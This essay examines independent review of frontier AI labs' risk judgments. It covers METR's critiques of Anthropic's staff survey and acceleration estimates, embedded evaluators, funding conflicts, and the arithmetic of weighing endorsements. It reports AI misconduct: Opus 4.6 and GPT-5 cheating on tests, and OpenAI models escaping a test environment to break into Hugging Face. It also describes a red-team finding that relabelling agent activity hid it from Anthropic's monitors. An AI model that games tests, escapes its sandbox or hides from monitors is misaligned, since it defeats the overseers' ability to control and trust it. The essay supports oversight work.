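Anthropic revised its report after reading the first draft of METR's review, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, a fact that anyone, including Anthropic, could have known.

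### May 2026: a survey that couldn't carry the argument

The report that used the miscounted staff survey addressed a different risk, that AI could automate research and make progress dangerously fast. Opus 4.6 had scored so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests no longer ruled out much. Anthropic therefore based its case that the risk was very low mainly on the opinions of 16 staff members.

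The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance under 50%. Fifteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as fifteen who put it at 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%" or letting people write any percentage.

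Of the five people who first gave higher answers, three thought a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

Following up only on the alarming answers can bias a survey even if nobody pressures the respondents. Imagine that 20 of 100 employees believe a model meets a threshold, and one person in ten misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The survey then gets 26 yeses, 8 of them mistakes. Checking those 26 leaves 18 instead of the true 20, because nobody contacts the two believers who said no by mistake.

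In its March review, METR had itself written that all five changed their answers. It had relied on Anthropic's account and repeated the mistake in good faith, learning only in later correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

The survey's wording also favored a reassuring answer. Its introduction described the survey to staff as one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the questions in the key table were about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people could judge AI's effect on their own work. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

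METR raised another problem with the argument, one that better survey answers wouldn't have fixed. Anthropic reasoned that if Opus 4.6 couldn't fully replace researchers, the danger was low. METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress enormously by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. METR also thought Anthropic needed to justify its assumption that AI research would show warning signs before other dangerous fields did.

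METR wrote two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the original version. The corrections removed one significant issue, the miscounted answer, and one minor issue, the omission of the word "modest" from Anthropic's description of the question. The survey's larger faults remained because rewriting the report couldn't fix them.

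Without outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research.

The process was also slow. METR received the private material on 6 March and sent Anthropic its finished reviews on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the reviews covered.

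### A warning threshold in August

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a security writer's commentary on the company's risk report (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements.

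METR put very different amounts of work into checking these two judgments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic's feedback didn't change any of their conclusions.

METR spent eleven weeks assessing automated research at Anthropic, using staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models.

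METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the results. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen before:

| Method | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
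| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the main estimate. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

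The figure for all developers may also be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup. They tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, but that other factors had mattered a lot in late 2025.

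The team also relied on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR thought much of what was redacted could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

### Was research twice as fast by July?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which Cotra (2026) summarises as two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI rather than more computing power or other inputs.

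According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI in the public version of its August report, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company was less sure. It gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

Using figures in the private report, METR worked out that a leading indicator Anthropic relied on pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly 2" would have told readers more than "less than 2". Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but it left out the most important uncertainty, which was whether the acceleration was already about 2.

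In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR considered it plausible, though far from established, that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is the closest any of METR's reviews has come to contradicting one of Anthropic's main judgments.

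Part of the difficulty is that "twice as fast" can mean twice the old rate of progress or twice the rate there would be without AI. Suppose progress is 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would be 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the old one, so progress is only about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. A company that reports one of these figures and a critic who reports the other can disagree even if they accept the same evidence.

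Anthropic hasn't disputed METR's main findings. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other companies go faster. The same week as METR's report, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

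### What could people see from outside?

Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She concluded from the public version and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. She relied on her colleagues' estimate, so her conclusion isn't a second independent opinion. Her contribution was to apply the company's definition more directly than the company or her colleagues had.

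She also worked out what a doubling would imply about individual researchers. Overall progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If their contributions to the old growth rate were s and c, and c stays the same, then doubling the total requires methods to improve faster by a factor of

$$\frac{2(s+c)-c}{s} = 2 + \frac{c}{s}$$

This figure is 2.5 if computing power contributed half as much as methods, and 3 if it contributed equally. Cotra also estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

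Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally in a standard economic model, output rises with the square root of labor, so increasing output 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster on average. This is strikingly close to Cotra's estimate, but the match shouldn't count for much, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and modest changes to Cotra's assumptions would give quite different numbers.

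In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested an explanation for Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 that didn't involve AI assistance. OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and AI agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's doubling could be the same one-off gain arriving later.

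METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It disagrees about what has kept progress fast since then, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. So an outsider with public data can produce a good rival explanation but can't tell whether METR has already refuted it.

The graph can also be read in more than one way. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw it several ways and found that a sudden jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits quite well. Including unreleased models helped METR on this question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump and no lasting change. Adding the newer unreleased models moved the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

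### When the outsiders were too sceptical

Many outsiders had expected much less acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. If METR is roughly right, the insiders were closer, even though they had a commercial incentive to boast about their products.

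The sceptics had defensible reasons. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took a company claim from April to mean that AI was as useful as having all technical staff work at four times their normal speed on everything, including meetings and thinking, and considered that very unlikely. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reviewed the public evidence in May and judged that an acceleration might have begun but that it was too early to tell.

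Other outsiders came nearer using only public information. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was similar in quality, every economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. His result was also about researchers' output, which has to rise by much more than a factor of two before overall progress doubles.

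Hjalmar Wijk of METR gave one warning almost a year before METR's big assessment, in a November 2025 thread reproduced in a post by wunan. He had read the public documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 and noticed that all of Anthropic's tests for automated research were close to saturation, while its heaviest users reported a median speed-up of 2. He thought those reports were inflated, but that Anthropic had given very little evidence against an imminent acceleration. METR made much the same complaint in May 2026, after months of private correspondence.

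### Other companies and other claims

An insider can also overstate a danger. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and some people suspected hype. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in its ability to find them. This distinction was more useful than a verdict on whether the announcement was hype, and drawing it required no access to the company.

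Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it invited outsiders to review its method for testing their risks. Anyone can download and retrain these models, so OpenAI first trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version didn't reach the company's "high" capability level. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed a draft of the study, received some private details and questioned its authors for an hour.

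According to OpenAI's documentation for the models, these reviewers made 22 recommendations. The company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It added a laboratory troubleshooting test that the model couldn't have seen in training, and replaced an outdated virology test. The conclusion stayed the same, but the evidence for it was better.

METR has assessed other OpenAI models more directly. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), its evaluation of GPT-5 before release used AI to help read the model's reasoning and detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a list of assumptions, like the one METR later gave Anthropic, made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. In this case, OpenAI's information mainly helped METR interpret its own tests.

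### Why did the outsiders notice?

The contributions have different causes, and some have more than one:

| Contribution | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Getting Anthropic to recheck the pressure on Opus 4's reasoning | Uncorrelated error: METR questioned an answer that insiders had accepted |
| Evidence that Opus 4.6 cheats | New information from METR's tests |
| Doubts about tests that a model may recognise | Different prior about how models behave |
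| Faults in the staff survey | Uncorrelated error, possibly incentives |
| Preferring "roughly 2" to "less than 2" | Possibly incentives |
| Late reasoning training as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up | Different prior |
| Separating the finding of software flaws from their exploitation | Uncorrelated error, possibly incentives |
| Better tests for gpt-oss | Uncorrelated error, from specialist knowledge |

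Incentives are the hardest cause to establish, because a careless summary and a self-serving one can look the same. The direction of the mistakes is a hint. In the staff survey, five features all made the risk look lower: the broad bottom option, the leading wording, the selective follow-up, the miscounted answer and the missing "modest". If each had been independently as likely to make the risk look higher as lower, the chance of all five making it look lower would be 1 in 32.

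That calculation exaggerates the case against Anthropic. METR was looking for weaknesses in a reassuring argument, so it was bound to find mostly mistakes that understated the risk, and one habit of thought could have produced several of them. The flawed experiment in the March review made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous than it probably was. Anthropic itself told METR about that experiment and the unanswered question.

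No outside review has yet overturned a company's overall judgment of risk. Like the Lewis committee with the reactor study, METR has mostly found that the arguments were weaker than the companies believed, without showing that the estimates were wrong. The companies' judgments may have survived review because they were sound, because reviewers share the companies' assumptions, or because "low" is too vague to refute.

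Nobody can yet score these judgments against outcomes either, because a few years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence about a small risk.

Some steps in the arguments are easier to score, and METR has repeatedly asked Anthropic for predictions that could prove false. For example, in August both organisations could have published a probability that progress would reach twice its old rate by October. Readers could now compare the two forecasts, although they would first have to agree on whether the rate had doubled, since estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9.

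## How should outside review of a lab's risk judgment be arranged and weighed?

METR got Anthropic to recheck how it had trained Claude Opus 4 only because Anthropic had agreed to answer METR's questions. But a reviewer who needs a company's help has to stay on good terms with it and accept its rules about publication, and may gradually come to see things as its staff do.

Giving an outside reviewer inside access can cost more in lost independence than it adds in knowledge. Suppose a company's estimate has an error variance of 1. An outsider working from public material has an error variance of 4, but their errors correlate at only 0.1 with the company's. The best weighted average of the two estimates has an error variance of 0.86. If the outsider instead works in the company's office, their error variance falls to 1.44, but they talk to the same people and read the same documents as the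 staff, so the correlation rises to 0.7. The best average then has an error variance of 0.97, which is worse than before even though the outsider's own estimate is much more accurate.

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured how strongly an AI company's errors correlate with its reviewers'. They also apply only to combining estimates. Access helps more clearly with finding faults, since a demonstrated fault is real even if whoever found it otherwise shares the company's outlook.

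### How far inside do reviewers get?

Most outside evaluations have tested models through an external interface, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They argue for *embedded* evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. By late 2026 reviewers had worked at four levels:

| Level of access | What the reviewer sees | Example |
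|---|---|---|
| Public material | Whatever the company publishes | Cotra's argument that Anthropic had crossed its acceleration threshold |
| Model testing | The model, sometimes before release or without its safeguards | METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Document review | Unredacted reports, internal drafts and answers to questions | METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on Opus 4.6 |
| Embedded work | Internal systems, staff and records, usually on site | METR's test of Anthropic's internal monitoring |

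The last example, from March 2026, is the best evidence for embedding. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's activity and hid it from the monitors. METR thought this flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

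Working on site doesn't guarantee good access, though. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

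In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions. Six METR employees are embedded at the company, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that it can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

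Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accounting rules would disqualify auditors with similar ties. Gyges also says that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

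The point about authority is hard to dispute. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. The social ties matter more for some tasks than for others. A reviewer who is friends with Anthropic's engineers can still prove that the monitoring has a gap, but the friendship could easily affect the reviewer's judgment of whether a risk counts as "low".

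Secrecy can also weaken an evaluator's internal checks. METR limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved (METR, 2026). This is a sensible way to prevent leaks, but colleagues who might have objected to a conclusion presumably never see the evidence for it.

### From a veto to a right to redact

Anthropic could veto METR's October review of its misalignment argument or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they expected later work to have different terms. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post.

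METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had better terms for readers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR shared its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore knew that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence, but they still couldn't check that evidence themselves.

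A committee of the British Parliament asked to see the missing material. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused in a letter of 4 December because the information could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published before METR's assessment, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She thinks readers have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with using overly friendly ones. She admits that METR's own report on the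 Hugging Face incident fell short of this, because it described the methods but left out the prompts and code.

Embedding evaluators in a lab makes Cotra's aim harder to achieve, because with deeper access, more of what they learn is secret. A second evaluator who sees the same unredacted evidence could at least tell the public whether the first interpreted it reasonably.

### OpenAI's four assessors

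On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training by reward) run so far and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

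Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect it if they did. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

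The rule about conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing a confused employee's mistake as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that employees know but nobody has written down.

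Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good partners but hasn't kept Altman's pledge of employee-like access, because assessors get only some internal resources, selected for each evaluation's needs. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, but he notes a report that Goodfire had turned down a possible takeover by OpenAI worth over $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence.

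### Who pays the evaluator?

Some evaluators don't share METR's policy of taking no money from AI companies. In September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

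Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't yet exist. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, so it has two reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

This fits poorly with the company's own criteria for evaluators, which include not depending financially or operationally on the company under review. The fees may hardly matter to a firm of Accenture's size, but they could matter a great deal to the team that does the evaluations.

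The prospect of a job can also bias a reviewer. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators should have to wait before joining a competitor of the company they reviewed, mainly to protect its secrets. American law bars some senior bank examiners for a year from taking paid work at the banks they supervised. A similar limit on working for the reviewed company would better address the bias seen among stock analysts, who flattered banks that might hire them.

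### What does the law require?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. Companies can choose whether to sign, but they must comply with the law behind the code. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

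Illinois's SB 315 would go further than the European code in one respect. Charnock and colleagues say it requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the law. In September 2026 they listed both SB 315 and the code among existing regulatory requirements.

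A compliance audit has a narrower scope than METR's reviews did. An auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed every step in its framework, even if the framework relied on a survey that couldn't distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 40% one. The European requirement comes closer to testing the company's judgment, because evaluators produce their own results. But a model evaluation alone doesn't cover how the company turns results into a risk estimate.

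Labs have also made voluntary commitments. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord.

### What do companies do with the findings?

Harvard's Belfer Center published the largest study of outside review, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in November 2026. It covers 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers extracted 1,120 findings and classified 211 as adverse results about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

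The researchers found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. To count, a response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to link it publicly and explicitly to the finding. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

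Companies may have fixed some of the 86% of findings counted as having no fix, because the measure misses quiet fixes and public fixes that the company doesn't attribute to anyone. OpenAI, for example, said GPT-5 was better in several areas that Anthropic had tested, but didn't credit Anthropic's tests. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, the true share without a fix would be 43%.

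The study also can't show whether a company had a good reason to do nothing. METR withdrew several objections to Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 after hearing private answers, and changing the model because of those objections would have been a mistake. The study omits findings that were never made public and problems that nobody looked for. Its first author, Stephen Casper, co-wrote the proposal for embedded assessments, which may matter because the study ends by recommending formal mechanisms for access and response.

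Still, companies could easily have lowered the figure. Whenever they had taken a suitable measure, they needed only to publish a sentence saying what they had changed and who had prompted it.

### Arranging a review that can correct the company

Reviewers should write down their own estimate before they see the company's. METR's March review repeated Anthropic's mistaken statement that all five employees had changed their survey answers, which shows how easily a careful reviewer can adopt an insider's error. Reviewers who adjust their estimates toward the company's also mislead anyone who combines the two. If a reviewer moves halfway and a reader then averages the two figures, the reviewer's original estimate gets a quarter of the weight, though the reader thinks it gets half.

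Outside reviewers should estimate the risk before reading the company's evidence, estimate it again afterwards, and publish both figures. In the study of classified intelligence reports, readers had to forecast before opening each report. Without those earlier forecasts, Mandel could not have separated the readers' own opinions from what they thought the reports implied.

Whoever selects the reviewers shouldn't choose them for the verdict they are likely to reach. Team B's pessimism made its warning nearly worthless as evidence about the Soviet Union, and reviewers' approval would be equally uninformative if a company hired only those it expected to be satisfied. The Gujarat scheme that made pollution auditors more honest included assigning them at random. There may be too few qualified AI evaluators for random assignment, but someone other than the company could choose them.

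The Gujarat auditors were paid from a central pool, which is roughly what Anthropic says it would prefer. But credit rating agencies that took no money from the companies they rated weren't consistently more accurate, partly because those companies told them less. So AI evaluators paid by a pool or a government will also need a right to information that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators get whatever they request unless the company gives them a specific reason for refusing.

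Using reviewers with different methods also helps, provided they examine the same claim. OpenAI's four assessors use quite different methods, but each has its own focus, so they may seldom check one another's work. Two of them could separately test whether training rewarded a model for subversion, one by reading the training records and the other by examining the model's internal workings. The overlap between the faults they found would give a rough idea of how many both had missed. Reviewers who differ only in where they work may add less, just as AI models from different developers still shared many of their mistakes.

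Finally, the company should have to reply in writing. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from outside reviewers of its gpt-oss tests, but readers could learn this only because OpenAI published the count. Charnock and colleagues want the company to make a named senior employee responsible for the response, publish which recommendations it will adopt, and report its progress. Unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body. Replying also protects the company by letting it explain why an objection is wrong.

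### What is an endorsement worth?

A reader can weigh an endorsement much like a clean result from a red team, except that reviewers sometimes object to sound arguments. Let q be the chance that a company's risk argument has a critical flaw, d the chance that a reviewer catches the flaw if it exists, and f the chance that they object to a sound argument. After an endorsement, the chance of a flaw is

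$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d) + (1-q)(1-f)}$$

Suppose q is 10% and f is 5%:

| Critical flaws the reviewer catches | Chance of a flaw after an endorsement | Chance of a flaw after an objection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 40% |
| 80% | 2.3% | 64% |

Medical reviewers caught only about 30% of the major errors planted in papers, so the middle row's assumption isn't especially pessimistic. An objection from a reviewer with that record is fairly useful, but an endorsement provides very little reassurance. If three such reviewers with independent errors all endorsed the argument, the chance of a flaw would fall to 4.3%. An endorsement from a single reviewer who catches 80% of flaws would lower it further.

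The endorsement lowers the estimated danger only by making a flaw in the argument less likely. Suppose the danger is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it isn't. Before the review, the estimated danger is about 11 in 10,000. An endorsement lowers it to about 8.5 in 10,000 if the reviewer catches 30% of flaws, and to about 3.3 in 10,000 if they catch 80%.

Nobody knows which row METR belongs in. A company and an outside body could find out by planting errors in draft risk reports, as the medical journal did with papers. Reviewers would have to know this might happen, and someone would have to remove the errors before anybody relied on the reports.

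Real reviews are also harder to interpret than a simple yes or no. In May, for example, METR (2026) endorsed Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but not the argument for it. METR relied partly on the absence of public reports of trouble, so a reader who had already taken that absence into account shouldn't count it again.

### When the review never appears

When a company can veto a review's publication, readers should also treat a missing review as evidence of a flaw. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of critical flaws and the other figures stay the same. One review in ten never appears for innocent reasons, such as delay, and the company blocks half of the remaining reviews that object to its argument. If a reader knows that a review took place and it never appears, the chance of a flaw rises from 10% to about 29%. If the company never used its veto, the chance would stay at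 10%.

This works only if people know about the review, as they did when METR reviewed Anthropic's staff survey. If a company can hide both the review and the veto, it can block criticism with almost no consequences. Published reviews will then be more favorable than reviews overall. In this example, 12.5% of all reviews contain objections, but only 6.7% of the published ones do.

If a company can veto publication of a review, a published, honest endorsement is worth as much as it would be without the veto, because the veto blocks only objections. But reviewers who know about the veto may soften a criticism to get it published. They then in effect catch fewer flaws, so their endorsements deserve less weight. Readers can't see this softening, which is a better argument against vetoes than how often companies have used them.

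Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control and companies to have only a narrow right to redact. But they also note that exit clauses could let a company withdraw from an evaluation before publication. That would in effect restore the company's veto over publication, unless the evaluator could announce the withdrawal.
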